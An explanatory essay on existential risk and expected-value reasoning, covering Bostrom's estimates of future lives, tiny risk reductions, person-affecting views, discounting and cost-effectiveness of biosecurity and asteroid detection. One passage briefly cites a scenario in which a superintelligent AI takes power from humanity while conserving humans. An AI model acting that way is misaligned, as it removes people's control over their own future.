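# Very small probabilities of reducing existential risk and what expected-value reasoning does with them

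## Existential risk, probability and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. Much of the philosophical interest in existential risk comes from the number of people who could live if humanity survives. That number could be vastly larger than today's population, so an action that makes survival very slightly more likely might do more good, on average, than one that certainly saves many people now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. His claim relies on a notion of catastrophe, a notion of probability, a rule for combining probability with value, and a view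 about whose lives count.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction risk is the narrower term. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows that it takes some care to say which extinctions would be disasters. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry must be about dying out early. It also wouldn't be a cause for regret in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species and flourished, or if humanity left an uninhabitable Earth and lived just as well elsewhere. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

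Even this version leaves out outcomes that worry researchers just as much, such as a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild, or a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves adds a climate so altered that the Earth supports far fewer people for the rest of its habitable life. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts such cases into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form from which it cannot escape. Ord describes them all as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord does not mean that only humans count.

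Extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. *Homo sapiens* could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe if its successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Calculations still tend to use extinction as their example because it is easier to count, since the number of future people afterwards is zero.

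### Probability without a track record

No one can estimate the probability of human extinction from past cases, as an insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down this year by counting houses and fires. Extinction has never happened, and no one would survive to record it. The geological record gives a rough rate for the very largest asteroid impacts, about one every 150 million years, but no comparable rate exists for an engineered pandemic or for AI.

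Probability in this field usually means credence, or degree of belief, from 0 to 1, held on the available evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the traditional way to measure a person's credence, which is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone for whom 30 pence is the fair price of a £1 bet on rain has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Strictly, the stakes should be in units of value, not money, since a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The test works badly for the end of the world, because it is hard to see how anyone could use the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed such a bet, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The standard fix is to ask what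 price a person regards as fair, whether or not they ever place the bet.

On the most permissive theory, a person can hold almost any credences, provided that they obey the laws of probability, so that rain and no rain add up to 1, and change in the right way when new evidence comes in. These two rules allow many opinions that most people would call crazy. Many philosophers also require a credence to match how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Greaves works with probabilities of this sort, while granting that limited creatures may find it difficult to work out what these probabilities are.

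Rain forecasts can be checked. If a good forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about ten of them, and anyone who trusts her can use her estimate. Nobody can build up such a record by forecasting human extinction.

Bostrom uses an example to show that a danger can matter even when no one knows its frequency. Someone comes to a cave and cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Even if the cave is in fact empty, it is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in. A reasonable person stays out if the harm she expects from entering outweighs the benefit, and she can judge this without statistics on how often caves contain lions. Bostrom treats the first atomic bomb test in the same way. Beforehand, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but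 Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk given what people knew at the time.

The cave example shows only that a risk can deserve attention without a measured frequency. It doesn't settle whether the credence in a lion should be one in three or one in ten thousand. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He had no set of similar crises from which to calculate a frequency, and the wide range probably reflected his real uncertainty.

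### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With probabilities *p* and values *v*:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather, so the expected value is 5. If she leaves it at home, the expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so she should take it.

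Different values can change the decision even if the forecast and her order of preference stay the same. If the umbrella walk is worth 4, getting wet is worth 2 and the free-handed walk is worth 8, then taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so she should leave it. The calculation therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not only which is better. This difference is much harder to judge when the outcomes are the survival and extinction of humanity than when they are staying dry and getting wet.

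The word "expected" can mislead, because an expected value need not be a result that anyone expects. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions save a life for around $4,000 on average. At that rate, a $100 gift saves 0.025 lives in expectation, although any actual gift saves a whole number of lives. If forty people each give $100, together they save one life on average, and most of them will individually have saved no one.

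The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value. A close relative of this rule is expected utility theory, in which "utility" is a number for how much someone prefers an outcome, or how preferable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The entry also lists four major challenges to the theory, including values without any upper limit and probabilities that nobody can state precisely. Both of these challenges arise when the whole future is at stake.

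One common defence of the rule also looks weaker in this setting. The defence is that a person who decides about umbrellas by expected value should do well over years of walks, because the lucky and unlucky days average out. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the outcomes cannot average out in the same way. The rule may still be right for single choices, but then it needs some other argument.

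Greaves tentatively prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, rather than of its actual value. If the definition used actual value, helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a chain of coincidences no one could have foreseen, to a permanent worldwide tyranny a century later. It would be at least strange to call it that. "Large" might mean 90 per cent, or 50, and Greaves accepts this vagueness because the ordinary concept is just as vague.

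### Millionths of a percentage point

These arguments involve very large and very small numbers, which authors write as powers of ten. 10³ is 1 followed by three zeros, or 1,000. 10⁻³ is 1 divided by 1,000, or 0.001. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10⁶ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10³. Multiplying two powers of ten adds their exponents, so 10⁻³ × 10⁵ = 10².

Percentages need more care, because "one per cent lower" has two meanings. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation that drops from three per cent to two, which is a fall of one percentage point and also a fall of 33.3 per cent. With risks the gap between the two can be much wider. Call the probability that a catastrophe happens if nobody does anything further the baseline risk, and the amount by which an action lowers it the risk reduction. Take a baseline of 10 per cent,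 purely for illustration:

| Change | Absolute risk reduction | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | 9% |
| One per cent of the baseline (a relative reduction) | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 9.9% |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | 9.999999% |

The last row shows the reduction in Bostrom's claim, a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. This is slightly more than the probability of a fair coin landing heads 27 times in a row. Only the *reduction* is tiny. The baseline risk in the table is a substantial one in ten, and it stays at practically one in ten after the action.

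Even a very small reduction in risk can have a large expected value if enough lives are at stake. If a catastrophe would kill ten billion people (10¹⁰, somewhat more than are alive now), then reducing its probability by 10⁻⁸ saves 10², or 100, lives in expectation. If the catastrophe would also prevent a thousand times as many future lives, and those count too, the figure is a little over 100,000. When the probability is ten times smaller, the expected value stays the same if the stake is ten times larger. Whether the stake can grow that much depends on whether people who do not yet exist should be counted.

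### Longtermism and the adding up of lives

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) is concerned with effects thousands or even millions of years off, whereas political talk of the long term usually means decades, or perhaps a century. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill define it, holds that nothing about what people do now matters more than how it affects the far future, which they take to start about a hundred years from now. Their more exact version is that, in the most important decisions people now face, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They judge options by the information available at the time of the decision, not by how things turn out, which is why they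 use credences and expected values.

Most of the calculations also assume an impartial additive view of value. The view is impartial because a life counts the same whoever lives it and whenever they live. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The view is additive because the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so a future with twice as many equally good lives is twice as good. On this view, the loss from extinction includes the lives of the people it kills and, at full weight, every good life that would have followed. There could be so many of these future lives that the deaths make up very little of the total loss.

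Many people reject this. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so it is unclear how bad it would be if future people never existed. People who give very strong priority to preventing suffering may not count extinction as bad. Some who accept adding up value in this way think humans harm other species so much that an early end to humanity would be a net gain. Greaves mentions all these views and notes that even people who hold them could regard a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

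Greaves and MacAskill adopt the additive view as a working assumption, and argue that their conclusion survives several ways of relaxing it. They are less sure about their assumption on how to treat very small probabilities, and say that their case may depend on it. The walker with the umbrella and the philosopher with 10⁻⁸ are doing the same expected-value calculation, and few people would object to acting on the walker's answer. Some philosophers would act on such answers however small the probability, as long as the possible outcome was good enough, a position called fanaticism. Others take the same results as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

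## The argument from the size of the future

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He thinks most people believe the opposite. The number of deaths supports their view, since in a world of eight billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million.

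The reason is that the 80 million survivors of the war that kills 99 per cent could rebuild and have descendants, so that war would only interrupt civilisation. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The war that kills everyone would therefore end that history almost at its start.

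Parfit expects two groups with very different values to agree that extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, where the highest achievements are probably still to come. Only the utilitarians, though, have an obvious way to put a number on how much worse extinction would be. A thousand times as many equally happy people have a thousand times as much happiness, but it isn't clear that they achieve a thousand times as much of what matters in art or science.

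The numerical version of the argument, which Bostrom made famous, needs six premises:

1. The future could contain a very large number of good lives.
2. A life counts equally whenever it occurs.
3. Bringing a good life into existence has value.
4. Extinction would forfeit all the good lives that would otherwise have followed.
5. People should rank their options by expected value.
6. Some actions available now lower the risk of extinction.

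If all six premises hold and the numbers are large enough, then lowering existential risk very slightly is worth more than a large and certain benefit to people alive today. Every premise has critics. Some doubt that humanity would last long enough, or grow numerous enough, for the future to be as large as the argument requires. Others doubt that expected value is a sound guide when the probabilities are tiny.

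### Risk against delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* starts with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Stars are burning energy that could support people, so every year of delay loses lives that could have been lived. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay loses 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers could run human minds as software, Bostrom's estimate rises to about 10³⁸ lives per century.

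Bostrom argues that safety should matter far more to a utilitarian than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts Bostrom's conclusion that, for utilitarians who reason this way, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

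This comparison depends on how long the future would last relative to any delay that people could plausibly cause. It doesn't depend on how many people could live around a star, because doubling that number doubles the losses from both delay and extinction. The example also uses a risk reduction of a whole percentage point, which is a million times larger than the one in Bostrom's best-known claim.

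### The two multiplications

That claim comes from a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, in which Bostrom compares reducing risk with saving lives now. Here the number of future lives does matter, and he gives three estimates. The most modest assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The others add space settlement and then simulated minds, meaning minds that run on computers:

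| Who the estimate counts | Bostrom's figure | In lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ lives | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans in the reachable universe | 10³⁴ life-years | 10³² |
| Simulated human minds | 10⁵⁴ life-years | 10⁵² |

These figures describe what the available time, matter and energy could support. They are not forecasts of what will happen.

Bostrom's first multiplication uses the smallest of them. He takes a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

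10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

The result is 100 million lives, a hundred times the million in the comparison. The calculation treats 10¹⁶ as the number of lives humanity would lose on average, which assumes that survival now guarantees a billion more years. If there were only a 1 per cent chance of that long future, and no lives to count otherwise, the result would drop to a million lives and the two options would tie. Bostrom replies that 10¹⁶ is conservative because it leaves out space settlement and software minds. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10³² lives would alone add 10²³ lives to the average. This reply has force, but it defends the first calculation by adding another small probability of a much larger number of lives.

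The second multiplication starts from the 10⁵² simulated lives and gives that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰. The risk reduction is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰, so the sum should be:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

The published paper instead says that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too small.

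The slip does not affect Bostrom's conclusion. He needed to show only that a minute reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, and both the printed 10²⁰ and the correct 10³⁰ are far more than a billion. The correct figure would have to fall by twenty-one orders of magnitude to reach a billion, so small adjustments to the inputs would not overturn the conclusion. Someone who finds it absurd has to reject a premise or argue that an input is wrong by a margin almost never seen in ordinary estimates.

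### Maxipok

Bostrom concludes from these sums that people acting out of impersonal concern for the good of all should, as a rule of thumb, make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. He calls this rule maxipok and counts any future without an existential catastrophe as OK. He doesn't mean it to replace promises, family duties or every other moral aim.

Someone who follows maxipok asks which option makes catastrophe less likely, and doesn't have to estimate how many people will live around distant stars or how happy they will be. The rule can stand in for expected value if the gap between catastrophe and the OK outcomes is so wide that differences among the OK outcomes hardly matter. Critics of maxipok deny that the gap is that wide.

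Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the older rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Suppose a government can fund either a watch for asteroids or public festivals. The worst outcome of either choice is extinction, since no asteroid programme removes every danger, but that outcome is slightly better if people have enjoyed some festivals first. Under maximin, the government should therefore fund the festivals. Bostrom notes that maximin implies everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, the government should fund the asteroid watch because it makes survival more likely.

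### People who might never exist

Almost all the lives in these sums belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. On person-affecting views, these people have no claim to be created, because if they are never born, there is no one to lose anything. Nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives are therefore left out of the sum.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, tests this view with an imagined case of extinction. People discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them infertile, and everyone chooses it. When they die, human history ends. Nobody is worse off, so a strict person-affecting principle implies that nothing bad has happened and nobody has acted wrongly. Parfit calls such principles deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and concedes that it is natural to doubt whether anything can be bad if it is bad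 for no one.

Parfit replies with what he calls the non-identity problem. A woman named Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease that kills at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because its life is well worth living and it would never have existed if she had waited. Public policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. A cheap energy policy that worsens global warming also changes the details of people's lives, and so which children they conceive. After a few centuries, the people killed by its floods and heatwaves would never have existed under the cleaner policy. The cheap policy is worse for none of them, so a strict person-affecting principle gives no grounds for condemning it. Parfit takes this as a decisive reason to reject the principle.

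I find no escape for the strict principle here.

The reply does not rule out a weaker view, though, because Clare has one child whichever way she chooses. Someone can agree that, for any given number of people, it is better if they live well, and still deny that it is better for more people to exist. Parfit says that cases where the number of people differs raise the hardest questions, and extinction is the most extreme of these cases.

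The case for valuing new lives therefore also needs the claim that creating a person can be good for that person. Parfit argues for this in an appendix to the 1984 book, even though never creating the person would not have been bad for anyone. If saving a baby just after its life starts benefits the child, it is odd to deny that starting the life did too. Parfit claims only that it is defensible to believe that creating someone can benefit them.

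Adding up lives leads to a well-known problem. In world A, everyone has an excellent life. World B adds a second group of the same size, far away, whose lives are worth living but less good. If good lives add value, B is better than A. World C has the same people as B, but the worse-off group has gained more than the better-off group has lost, so that everyone is equal. C seems better than B, yet it has twice as many people as A and all of them are worse off than anyone in A. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living, which by this reasoning is better than A. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 1984 he could not find a theory that avoided it and also gave the right answer about Clare. The 2017 essay proposes a solution, but Parfit died the day after submitting the unfinished draft.

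Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can still think extinction would be a vast loss, as long as future lives would be well worth living. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, considers the additive view, person-affecting views and averagism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, and sides with a "serious" view of extinction over a "dismissive" one. Greaves also finds that people who hold the additive view have some reason to support a smaller population, because of its effect on extinction risk, so valuing future lives needn't mean wanting as many people as possible at once.

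Some person-affecting views reverse the argument. Many people think that creating a miserable life is bad but that creating a happy one is not good. If they are right, extinction prevents all future misery, and its only bad effect is the harm to people who already exist.

### Counting only people alive now

That harm is large in itself. Bostrom's 2003 paper considers a utilitarian who cares only about existing people. If those people have no real chance of living to see humanity settle space, extinction takes some decades of life from each of them, and other good causes may compete with preventing it. If they do have a chance of enormously long lives, that chance accounts for most of the expected value. Preventing extinction then still matters a great deal, but so does settling space quickly, because people die in the meantime.

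Gregory Lewis worked out the more modest case in 2018. There were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so sudden extinction would have taken about 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years of life in total. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and assumed that spending a billion dollars a year would lower it to 0.99 per cent. A year's spending then cuts that year's risk by about one in a million and saves roughly 250,000 years of life, at $4,000 each. When Lewis replaced the single figures with ranges, the model gave an average of $9,200 per year of life. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much health spending in rich countries.

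This estimate leaves out future generations and doesn't rely on astronomical numbers. Its weak point is the assumed effect of the billion dollars, which nobody has measured. If the effect were a tenth as large, each year of life saved would cost ten times as much.

Leaving out future people has a stranger effect when the dangerous thing might also save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether people alive today would gain from superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once,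 life expectancy rises when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. Average life expectancy breaks even at that figure, but the figure does not show how much risk people should accept. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

His fuller models include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If people have 40 years left on average, about one in forty dies each year, so when the risk is fairly low, an extra year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by around two percentage points. In the 2003 calculation, cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. Most of that difference comes from whether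 the calculation includes future generations.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which includes future generations, for other work, and says that his models do not by themselves imply any policy. When he posted the paper online, he again stressed that it leaves out important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

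### Discounting later lives

Another way to reduce the estimated value of the future is to give later lives less weight. Economists often use a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as a year today, and a year of life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th as much.

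Even this low rate greatly changes the result of Bostrom's first multiplication. With a steady population, an endless future counts for only about as much as 100 present years. His billion people on Earth for a billion years then count as 10⁹ lives instead of 10¹⁶, and a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth ten lives instead of 100 million. A reduction of a whole percentage point would still be worth ten million lives. Discounting therefore undermines the claims about minute reductions much more easily than it undermines the case for reducing extinction risk.

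But discounting welfare itself has consequences that few people can accept. Parfit says that at 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives about 300 million, which is no easier to defend. A government that buried nuclear waste could treat 300 million deaths in 400 years as no worse than one death next year, purely because they would happen later.

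Economists have better reasons for discounting future effects than when they occur, but Parfit argues that each reason supports adjusting for something other than time. Distant effects are often less certain, which is a reason to give them lower probabilities. Future people may be richer, in which case an extra pound does them less good, but this reason doesn't apply if they turn out poorer. Money invested today grows, so compensating a future victim may cost little now. That doesn't make the injury smaller, and it is irrelevant if nobody pays the compensation.

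Another worry is that without discounting, morality could require present people to make any sacrifice for the sake of the future. Parfit answers that people with this worry should put a limit on the sacrifices that morality can require. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it can favour preventing a small catastrophe soon over a huge one later even when both would require the same sacrifice. The distinction matters for Bostrom's argument too, because someone can accept that reducing extinction risk has enormous value and still deny that people must give up most of what they have to achieve it.

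Partiality is harder to dismiss. Most people think they may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps more about their grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit allows for this, but argues that the weight should stop falling at some level above zero, since even strangers count for something, and that grave harms shouldn't be discounted this way. Mogensen's *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (2019) defends this "discounting for kinship" against Parfit's objections and argues that its apparent limitations largely disappear for social discounting.

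The result then depends on how far the weight falls. If it levelled off at a thousandth, Bostrom's 100 million lives would count as 100,000, fewer than the million people he compares them with. The corrected sum for simulated minds would still be 10²⁷.

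## What the tiny probabilities measure

Bostrom chose a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ to show how little would be enough, not to estimate what any donation, career or government programme could achieve. People who do try to estimate that start from the probability of the catastrophe, which is much larger, and arrive at a tiny number after a few multiplications and divisions. Much of the disagreement over whether the probabilities are absurdly small comes from people looking at different stages of the same calculation.

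### Four quantities

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. This is the baseline risk. Engineers propose a $50 billion mission that would have one chance in ten of deflecting the asteroid if it is on course. The mission would lower the risk from 50 per cent to 45, which is a relative reduction of 10 per cent and an absolute reduction of five percentage points. If every dollar contributes equally, each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 0.05 divided by 50 billion, or 10⁻¹², and a $100 donation lowers it by one in ten billion.

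The donor's effect is minute, although the asteroid is terrifying and the mission is plainly worth having. This happens whenever a job is big and each person supplies a small part of it. In general:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

share of one dollar = absolute reduction ÷ cost of the programme

Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ has to be an absolute reduction in risk. Estimates for actual programmes often start from a relative reduction, so they also need a baseline risk to convert it to an absolute one.

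### From a programme to a dollar

The philosopher Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, works through a real case with inputs that he means to be cautious. He takes a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century, which was the median answer from a group of forecasters with good track records, and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. The cost and the effect come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who estimate that $250 billion spent on health systems over a century would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from engineered disease. The absolute reduction is:

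0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

Dividing by the cost gives the share of one dollar:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷

If ten billion people live on Earth in every century for a billion years, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and each dollar saves 4 lives in expectation.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best public health programmes save a life for about $3,500. By Tarsney's figures, spending the same amount on biosecurity saves 14,000 lives in expectation, but the chance that it prevents extinction is about one in seven trillion. The 14,000 depends on the estimate that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives on average, which several critics think is far too high. But biosecurity would still save more lives in expectation unless that estimate fell below about seven trillion, roughly 900 times the present population.

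Tarsney also assumes that every dollar achieves as much as the one before. Real programmes tend to do the cheapest and most useful things first, so later dollars usually achieve less.

The $250 billion has a firmer basis than the 1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a World Bank estimate that it would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The Bank expected this to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, because anyone who built a disease to kill everybody would probably build it to defeat medicine. The 1 per cent is a deliberately low guess, and nobody has measured the true effect.

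For the baseline risk they tried three methods:

| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Estimate how often research on dangerous pathogens will cause a pandemic, and give each pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
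| Extrapolate from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The costs are calculated on the assumption that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ years of life. The highest baseline is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and the cost of saving a year of life varies by the same factor. Tarsney's baseline of 0.1 per cent lies within the range from the conference survey. Greaves and MacAskill exclude that survey as flawed and average the other two methods to get 1 in 22,000. With their baseline, a dollar reduces the risk by about 1/22 as much as it does in Tarsney's calculation.

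Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their numbers are good only for comparing orders of magnitude. Under all three of their methods, preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller biological attacks, for which the same spending works out at $250,000 or more per year of life saved. The comparison with ordinary medicine is less secure if distant generations count for little. At discount rates of 1 or 5 per cent a year, only the survey's baseline gives a cost below $100,000 per year of life, which rich countries generally consider reasonable.

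In 2017, Benjamin Todd made a more optimistic guess that spending $100 billion on reducing extinction risk could lower it by one percentage point, for example from 4 per cent to 3. That is 10⁻¹³ per dollar, 2,500 times Tarsney's figure, and with 10¹⁷ lives at stake each dollar saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Part of the gap arises because Todd's estimate is for spending on reducing extinction risk in general, while Tarsney's is for spending on ordinary health systems. The rest comes from different judgements about quantities that no one has observed.

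### The price of looking for asteroids

Asteroids offer better data. In the 1990s NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, which tracks objects that pass near the Earth in order to find any on a collision course. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had found nearly all the asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate its value with inputs from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*:

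1. The chance that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million.
2. If one hits, the chance of human extinction is 1 per cent.
3. Advance warning would let people deflect the asteroid or stock up on food, and so remove 5 per cent of that extinction risk.

Together these give an absolute reduction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. If 10¹⁸ lives are at stake, which Greaves and MacAskill call their low estimate, $100 saves 500 lives in expectation, at 20 cents each. Thorstad quotes their figure as 14 cents a life, but the inputs in Greaves and MacAskill's June 2021 paper give 20 cents.

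Six cents don't affect the argument, but changing the inputs can. Greaves and MacAskill also consider a future of only 10¹⁴ lives, in which case the survey costs about $2,000 per life saved, half their figure for bednets. Newberry assumes the same 10¹⁴ lives, puts total spending to date at around $600 million, and arrives at $18,000 per life, which would make bednets the better buy.

The 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the calculation is the chance, judged before anyone had looked, that the survey would find an asteroid on course to cause extinction and that the warning would then help prevent it. This is a narrower quantity than the fall in the estimated risk. According to Big Think, the estimated chance of an extinction-level impact was about one in 200 million per year before Spaceguard and is now below one in 15 billion. It fell by almost 99 per cent without anyone moving an asteroid, because astronomers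 looked and found nothing on its way.

The three estimates fit into one table. For comparison, the last row puts 10¹⁷ lives at stake in each case:

| | Health systems (Tarsney) | Extinction risk in general (Todd) | Asteroid survey (Greaves and MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 100 | 1 in 150 million |
| Relative reduction | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
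| Cost | $250 billion | $100 billion | $71 million |
| Share of one dollar | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Lives saved per dollar | 4 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The baseline risk from engineered disease is 150,000 times that from asteroids, but a dollar spent on disease does only about eight times as much good, because the asteroid survey was so cheap. A higher baseline leaves more risk to remove, but how much a dollar removes also depends on how hard the problem is and how much the remedy costs.

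### Risks of one in a million

Numbers like 10⁻¹⁷ make many people suspect a Pascal's mugging, in which an extremely unlikely promise wins an expected-value comparison because the promised payoff is enormous. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argues that people raise this suspicion too early, since societies routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider it prudent. So a probability of a millionth or more is no reason in itself to dismiss a project.

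His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and this causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still use planes that can land on one engine, train pilots for engine failure in simulators, and have them plan for it in a briefing before every take-off. A pilot who skipped one of these briefings would almost certainly land safely, but hardly anyone thinks that doing them is a case of Pascal's mugging.

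One in a million is the baseline risk here, and a single briefing lowers it by much less than a millionth. That seems to strengthen Lewis's case, but people who approve of the briefings are probably thinking of all flights together. Over ten million flights, a one-in-a-million risk means ten crashes.

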